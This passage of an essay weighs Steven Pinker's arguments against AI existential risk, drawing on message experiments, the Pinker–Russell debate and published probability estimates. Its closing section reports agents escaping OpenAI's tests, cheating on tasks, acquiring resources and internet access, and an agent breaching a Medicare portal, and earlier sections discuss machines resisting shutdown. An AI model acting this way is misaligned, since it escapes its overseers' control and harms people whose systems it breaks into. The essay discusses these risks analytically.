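The survey cannot show that warnings caused any of these attitudes. People under stress may expect the worst for the world and for themselves, and Randle and Eckersley found that belief in coming extinction went with slightly more personal stress. Some respondents may also have got the idea of extinction from scripture rather than from scientists, since more than half of those who thought it likely also believed in a final conflict between good and evil.

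People can also agree with a statement in a survey without acting on it. The University of Oxford's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites a poll from May 2012 in which one person in seven worldwide believed the end was near, and 8 per cent named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have acted on this belief by, for example, taking out large loans they never expected to repay. The 79 per cent who wanted to transform our way of life may not have done much about it either.

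Pinker introduces the survey with a line from The New York Times, that the facts should lead any reasonable person to conclude that "humanity is screwed". The line comes from Kai Bird's review of a book about nuclear weapons. Bird told Torres (2019, *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*) that he had not meant Armageddon was inevitable, although he does think someone will probably use nuclear weapons again. Pinker answered that he had only wanted some pithy words to introduce the subject of fatalism. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of misquoting, but it means that Bird, who was warning about one of the two threats Pinker calls unmistakable, is not an example of a fatalist.

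Torres also objects that Pinker treats people who worry about extinction as pessimists, when many of them hope for an extraordinarily good future and fear losing it. Torres says this fear inspired their own work, but that is weak evidence, because anyone the fear had paralysed would not have written about it.

A newer study separates kinds of belief that the 2013 survey did not. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes how the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues asked 1,409 American adults when they thought the world would end, whether people or God would cause it, and whether it would be a good thing. Each participant then read about one type of global risk, such as pandemics or unregulated AI. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. Those who thought the end was near considered the risks more severe and were more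 willing to support extreme action, such as spending a massive part of the national budget or imposing martial law. Those who thought God would cause the end were less willing to support such action.

These results count against Pinker's claim about despair but make his claim about false alarms more worrying, because a public that would accept martial law to stop a catastrophe could do great damage if the danger were imaginary. The study is observational, so it doesn't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes. Elsewhere, Billet partly agrees with Pinker. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, he thinks dread of a climate apocalypse weakens young people's motivation to do anything about it. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) adds that people who see no collective future are less likely to support measures such as higher taxes to pay for climate policy. Believing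 that a disaster is close seems to affect people differently from believing that there is no future to save.

### Experiments with alarming messages

Unlike a survey of existing beliefs, an experiment can show how a message affects people. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven ways of encouraging action on climate change with 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was designed to arouse negative emotions. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

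The negative message made people 12.1 per cent more willing to share climate information on social media, the largest gain for any of the eleven on any measure. None of the eleven reduced support for climate policy, though bad news might have done so if it made people give up. But the negative message did appear to reduce the number of trees participants funded through an optional, dull task, in which they searched for certain combinations of numbers and each page they finished paid for a real tree.

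That could be a sign of despair, but three other messages had the same effect, including an appeal to work together and an exercise in writing to someone in a future generation. These four also took the longest, so people may have had less time left for planting trees. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, some of the negative effects remained. The experiment suggests that alarm helps spread a message, but not that it gets people to make an effort.

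*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is the best test of messages about AI, and it comes from campaigners who believe that the risk of extinction is real. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18, and asked which message in each set was most likely and which least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children. Extinction came last, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

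The paper's explanation is that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. It acknowledges that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample, but says that many viewers at the time remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may be true, but the test did not examine any of these explanations. The test also only ranked messages against one another, so the message in last place might still persuade some people to act, and there was no evidence that it made anyone less likely to.

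People who hear the case at length seem to respond differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation about whether AI could end humanity. The audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if people develop it unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Support for making the risk a global priority also grew significantly, and 96 per cent of those who answered afterwards said it should be one. So these people became more frightened and keener on action. But people who go to a public talk on extinction are probably interested already, and saying that something should be a priority is much easier than working on it.

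### How to warn

In 2018 many people working on AI safety shared Pinker's dislike of alarm. Freitas-Groff recalls that when he suggested they do more to make the public aware of the risk, people who feared that exaggeration would do harm strongly opposed the idea. Since then Hubinger has published his odds of extinction and Coxon has reached an audience of millions, so the effect of such warnings on people matters more.

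The evidence somewhat supports warnings that tell people what they can do. Programmers could fix the millennium bug, and the question at Harvard was about AI that people develop unimpeded, which implies that they could impede it. Pinker pairs his warnings about climate change and nuclear war with lists of remedies. Someone who followed his example could warn that AI might kill everyone and immediately say what governments should do about it.

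Campaigners who respond to the message test by talking about jobs and children and leaving out extinction may get laws that do nothing about the danger that worries them most. The public may also feel deceived when it learns what they left out. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that concern about everyday matters can create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. That might work for some rules, such as one giving outside inspectors access to AI companies, but a law that keeps chatbots away from children would not stop a company from building superintelligence.

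A warning's effect also depends on who hears it. Torres complains that Pinker does not distinguish between warning specialists and warning the general public. Kelsey's example is a good reason not to tell seven-year-olds that they are doomed, but not a reason to keep real dangers from ministers. But ministers and presidents made the decision to invade Iraq. United Nations inspectors had been searching the country for banned weapons until a few days before the invasion, and more time might have shown that the alarm was false. Outside evaluators at AI companies, whom Amodei has offered to admit and Pinker also wants, could do similar work, either confirming that a system is dangerous or finding that it isn't before a frightened government does something drastic.

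## Is the probability of an AI catastrophe too small to count?

If AI has a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, limited money and attention are a reason to shift some of both from lesser dangers to AI. If the chance is one in ten billion, people can ignore it regardless of how much they can worry about or whether other problems are bigger. Pinker's argument works only if the probability is much closer to one in ten billion, and he has given several reasons to think it is.

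He defended them at length in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast debate. Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the best-known textbook on AI. Pinker also raised the finite budget, saying that the clever people who worried about extinction by AI were "misallocating our worry budget", and he named climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as better uses of their brains.

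### Would a clever machine want power?

Pinker has long argued that intelligence and the wish to dominate are different things. In 2014 he wrote that stories of an AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He thinks the two go together in people because natural selection favored ancestors who won contests for food and mates. He sees no reason why engineers designing a machine to translate documents would give it ambitions.

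People who fear AI mostly agree with this. Russell told Pinker he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who believed the problem was a will to dominate. Their argument relies on a distinction between final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. A machine whose only final goal was to cure a disease would still have a use for money and computers, and it could not finish the job if somebody switched it off. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), the Swedish mathematician Häggström credits this theory to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. He complains that he explained it on a panel in Brussels in 2017, and that minutes later Pinker made the mistake his explanation was meant to prevent.

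Pinker addressed the theory in 2020, calling it a fallacy that an intelligent system must protect itself. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in the toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony. These examples show that self-protection isn't inevitable. But an iPhone makes no plans, so it is a poor guide to how a machine that plans would behave. The bee fits Häggström's theory quite well, since it gives up its life for another goal. An AI running as a thousand copies might sacrifice one just as readily and still resist attempts to shut down the other 999.

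Training also matters, because a machine that has learned to stop whenever somebody tells it to might stop even if that means failing at its task. The theory is a good reason to expect trouble from a capable machine with the wrong goals, but it doesn't supply a probability.

### Would anyone hand over control without testing?

In the other common scenario, an AI harms people as a side effect of pursuing its goal. Pinker calls such scenarios "self-refuting". They require both the idiotic engineers he mocked in 2018, who hand over control without testing, and a supposedly brilliant machine that pursues one vague goal regardless of everything else. He points out that even carmakers fit brakes and a muffler. He also argued against Russell using Russell's own remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is simply what building bridges means.

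Russell answered that it makes no difference whether the machine has one goal or a thousand. A thousand goals still combine into a single ranking of possible futures, and people will have left something out of it. His example is the colour of the sky. Nobody lists it among human values, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A powerful optimiser will typically push whatever is missing from its list to an extreme if that helps with the things on the list. Similarly, when a government judges schools only on reading and maths, they stop teaching music.

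Russell was equally doubtful about testing. Intel tested its Pentium chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a bug in division. Testing a machine that acts in the world is much harder, because the testers would have to simulate the world too. Companies have also deployed systems with bad goals on a global scale. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who worked for Facebook, told Russell that only somebody extremely stupid would do that, but also said that Facebook had stopped optimising for clicks because it was the wrong objective.

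Pinker conceded that he had perhaps "overestimated the common sense of the AI community", but he had a good reply. If people and the physical world are too unpredictable for engineers to foresee every failure, they are also too unpredictable for a machine to outwit everyone flawlessly. This makes an effortless takeover less likely, but it is less reassuring about a machine that could still succeed after several failures, or one that does enormous damage without planning to take over.

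Russell also said, in the Future of Life Institute debate, that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He expected early warnings, and thought that if people could not solve the problem, they would put very strong restrictions on further development. His forecast was low because he expected people to worry and then act. If a probability is low only because people are working to lower it, it can't be a reason for them to stop. Similarly, flying is safe partly because investigators study every crash, so the low death rate is not a reason to stop investigating.

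### Is intelligence a quantity of power?

Pinker also doubts that "superintelligence" means much. He said in 2020 that in many discussions one could replace the word with "magic" and the sentence would read the same. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, however fast it thinks.

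Russell agreed that there is no single scale of intelligence. Chimpanzees beat people at some tests of short-term memory, but they would have little chance against us. He also explained how skill at a board game might extend to other tasks. A Go player can see the whole board, knows all the rules and has a couple of hundred legal moves at each turn. In the real world, much is hidden, people have to learn the rules as they go, and a plan may last for years. Researchers try to relax these restrictions without making the decisions worse. Russell expected this to take longer than most of his colleagues did, though he was fairly confident of superintelligence by the end of the century.

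By October 2026 there was much more evidence. Alexander cites research in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on any benchmark, from grammar to software engineering. Similarly, among people and several other kinds of animal, individuals that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He also cites a 2017 spoof paper, which argued that machines could never be larger than people because "size" lumps together height, width and volume, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

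The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Newer models are generally built with more data and computing power, which could raise all their scores together even if the skills had little else in common. In an email discussion with Pinker, the writer Richard Hanania suggested that long arguments about human IQ may have primed people to picture intelligence as a single scale covering every species and machine. But Alexander's argument requires only that later models will be better than people at the skills that matter here, such as planning, persuasion and hacking, and that could be true without a single scale.

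Pinker's point about knowledge is stronger. No machine, however clever, can tell whether a new drug works until somebody tries it. AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem does little to answer him, because a mathematical proof needs no laboratory. Hacking is better evidence, because an attacker has to learn about an unfamiliar system by probing it. Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an anniversary essay on the book of that name, write that by March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack as well as a nation state. Computer networks respond to a probe almost at once, whereas a drug trial takes years, so the limits Pinker describes would slow a machine far more in medicine than online.

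Later models have made the doubts about language models that Pinker expressed between 2019 and 2023 out of date, and progress has not slowed since. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm METR that Anthropic's models were improving on certain tests almost twice as fast as a year earlier. Extra computing power could not explain the change, which apparently came from AI's own help with the research. The claim that machines will never become capable enough to be dangerous is now a weak reason to think a catastrophe very unlikely, so Pinker has to rely mainly on arguments about the machines' goals and the people who control them.

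### Unknown is not the same as small

In a 2023 reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, Alexander called the move from "unknown" to "minuscule" the "safe uncertainty fallacy". The fallacy is to reason that because the future is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People would have no idea what it was going to do, and they would not find that reassuring.

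Pinker has the opposite worry, that if we devote resources to a danger without anyone showing that it is likely, we could do the same for any danger someone imagines. His example in the Future of Life Institute debate was "toxic killer gerbils" that nibble everyone to death. He said that some people multiply a tiny probability by an almost infinite loss, so the probability hardly matters and any imagined extinction can justify any expense. He feared that this reasoning would draw people clever enough to invent such dangers away from work on climate change, nuclear war and Alzheimer's disease.

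Russell replied that if we were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding killer gerbils, somebody ought to ask whether that was a good idea. His joke provides a way to tell the two cases apart, because nobody is breeding killer gerbils, while companies are trying to build superintelligence. They do not know how to control it, and their existing systems have already done things that nobody asked for. Pinker's objection is sound against people who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a trillion and rely on the vast number of future lives to make it matter. It does not work against Alexander, who puts the chance between one in five and one in three, because at those odds the risk to people alive today is reason enough to care.

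Uncertainty can raise the probability that a person should use when deciding what to do. Suppose a minister hears one adviser say 1 in 10,000 and another say 1 in 10, and finds them equally believable. The average is about 1 in 20, and it would barely change if the first adviser's figure were even lower. To get a tiny average, she would have to be almost certain that the second adviser was wrong, which she can't be if she has no idea who is right.

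The long record of failed prophecies does not justify that certainty. Palladium finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the first Industrial Revolution. The closest thing in the later nineteenth century was the "coal question", the idea that industrial civilisation would end when coal ran out. Today, the magazine argues, "demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". If that is right, people would probably have been alarmed about something anyway, so widespread alarm about AI is only weak evidence of danger. It still would not follow that AI is safe.

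A short record of failed predictions can't make the probability of an AI catastrophe minuscule on its own. According to a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has failed to happen n times in a row and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will happen next time is 1/(n + 2). Palladium describes four predicted dooms before AI, which would give a chance of one in six. Even fifty failures would leave about 2 per cent. One in six isn't a serious estimate, because the cases differ and we know other things about them.

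A danger can also remain after someone has dismissed it. Häggström recalls that in 2011 Pinker included a civilisation-ending nuclear world war among the things we "no longer have to worry about". Seven years later, Pinker counted it as one of two unmistakable threats.

### What people have estimated

Ord made the best-known comparison with climate change in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. These are one researcher's judgements, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if, in Pinker's favour, the AI figure were three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as likely as climate change to cause such a catastrophe.

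In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which about 170 people estimated the risks of catastrophe and debated them for months. About half were superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and most of the rest were specialists. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the median AI specialist gave it 3 per cent, a gap that the debate hardly narrowed.

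The superforecasters were the sceptics in this tournament, but they still rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They reversed that ranking for a disaster that would kill a tenth of humanity, giving nuclear war about a 4 per cent chance of causing one and AI about 2 per cent. Someone who wants to prevent extinction could therefore use these forecasts to justify focusing on AI, while someone who wants to prevent a billion deaths could use them to justify focusing on nuclear war.

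AI researchers tend to give higher figures. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10 per cent. A quarter put it at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more. Alexander adds that in the 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, 72 per cent wanted the field to give safety research more priority.

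Some of the newest forecasts come from AI systems. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that involves Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his work on forecasting. Its AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause at 8.5 per cent by 2050.

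| Who | When | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | 1 in 10 |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from climate change within 100 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists | 2022 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | 10% (median) |
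| Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | over 10% |
| AI forecasters | 2026 | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | under 5% |

These people answered different questions. "Disempowerment" includes futures in which everyone is alive but no human is in charge, so the researchers' 10 per cent covers more than extinction. An AI that killed a billion people would leave most of humanity alive, so that should be more likely than extinction. Yet Hubinger's probability of extinction within a decade is higher than the AI forecasters' probability of a billion deaths over a period more than twice as long.

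Some estimates are also conditional. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like today's understanding is human extinction. Someone could agree with that and still think extinction unlikely, because they expect governments to step in or the technology to take much longer. A reader of Hanania's newsletter made the related point that some optimistic forecasts surely allow for governments banning or restricting the technology. A low forecast that allows for regulation can't be used as an argument against regulation.

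All these figures are high enough to count. On the baseline assumptions in Jones's model, some spending on prevention is worthwhile once the risk reaches about a third of 1 per cent. The superforecasters' figure is only just over that, and it covers the rest of the century, whereas his model has a single risk about ten years away. Someone who accepted their figure and was also pessimistic about safety research could reasonably spend nothing.

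### Whether such numbers mean anything

Pinker objects that when nothing like an event has ever happened, a probability measures only the speaker's confidence. Breakthrough Journal writers who share this suspicion have called p(doom), the probability of doom, stupid. Even Hinton, who thought 10 per cent "not unreasonable", added that nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly. According to Bensinger and colleagues, he has at different times said 10 per cent within twenty years and "more than 50%".

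Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 reissue of their 2024 essay. If they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, they argue, you would want to see their evidence, and they think people forget to ask for it when the subject is AI. They object that no validated model or method produced the estimates of AI risk, which they see as vague fears presented as measurements. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects.

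*Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* explains the opposite view, that a person can assign a subjective probability to anything that might happen, including things that have never happened. People do this in ordinary life. A couple deciding whether to marry can't look up how often their own marriage has failed, but they will have some idea of the odds and will act on it.

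The critics are right that nobody has tested a method for estimating the risk of extinction. Tetlock usually tests forecasts by setting a deadline and waiting, but Harford points out that this doesn't work well for a prediction of extinction, since nobody would be left to check it. The project Harford describes tries to get round this by also forecasting smaller disasters, such as AI killing a thousand people, because people can check how often those happen. Market prices don't help in estimating the risk, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would end. The Business Times notes that buying shares in Anthropic, which rose 17 per cent above their offer price in November, makes sense whether or not the warnings are true, since the loss would not matter to anyone after extinction.

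But if the critics are right, their objection applies to low estimates too, because no validated model produced "minuscule", "completely hypothetical" or "preposterous" either. A sceptic who says that nobody can estimate the probability cannot consistently claim that it is tiny, and the crowding-out argument depends on that claim.

In November Pinker remarked that Alexander's odds make extinction by AI more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. He also noted that the most likely year in the *AI 2027* forecast was only six weeks away, though he acknowledged that its authors' median dates were somewhat later. But the Rubio comparison sets a contest that will be over in two years against a prediction to which Alexander has attached no date. An unlikely-sounding event with no deadline can reasonably be given higher odds than one with a fixed date, just as a man is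 more likely to break a leg at some point in his life than to win next month's raffle.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so an official who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public. This is a strong argument against banning a technology because a blogger estimated a one in three chance of catastrophe, but a much weaker one against funding research or letting inspectors into laboratories, which cost far less and might provide the missing evidence.

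The low forecasts came from people who also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave about a 2 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave about 9 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction than the specialists, were further off. This doesn't prove the low extinction forecasts wrong, but some of the optimism behind them may have come from expecting slower progress.

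### What the events of 2026 add

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in the summer are relevant to several of Pinker's reasons. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe swarms that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Nobody had given the agents a desire to dominate anyone. They had a hard task and internet access was useful for it, which is roughly what Häggström's theory predicts. But the agents were far from taking over, and millions of people use similar systems every day without catching them plotting against humanity.

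The same events raise a problem for the claim that engineers would never hand over control without testing, because they happened while OpenAI was testing. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, reports that the company noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. But he also reports that OpenAI has since decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns, which is closer to what Pinker would expect.

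Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws a different lesson from another incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. He argues that the real danger is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse. He may well be right about what the company should fix first. But a breach can be a failure of ordinary security and also show that an agent will break through a barrier to finish its task. Better security would help with both problems, at least until agents become good enough to get past it.

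How much these events should change a person's estimate of the risk depends on what it was before. Suppose someone thinks the summer's behaviour was three times as likely in a world where AI will eventually cause a catastrophe as in one where it won't. If their estimate was 1 per cent, it should now be about 3 per cent, but if it was one in a million, it should be about three in a million, and they would still be right to ignore the danger. Pinker can therefore accept everything that happened in 2026 and hardly change his mind, but only if his earlier reasons justified a figure as low as one in a million. Those reasons included the common sense of AI companies and the limits of language models, and he has since retreated on both.

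Some people closer to the technology have become more worried. The Business Times quotes Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, telling a lecture audience in November that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident". The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts come from people who were already worried, and the second is about what AI will be able to do rather than whether it will kill anyone.

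Russell's optimism in 2020 depended on early warnings and on how people responded to them. The warnings have now come. OpenAI has held back a model and Amodei has asked for a slower pace, but companies can reverse those choices. Russell's low forecast may prove right if governments impose the strict limits he expected, but he will lose one of his main reasons for it if they decide the probability was always too small to bother with.
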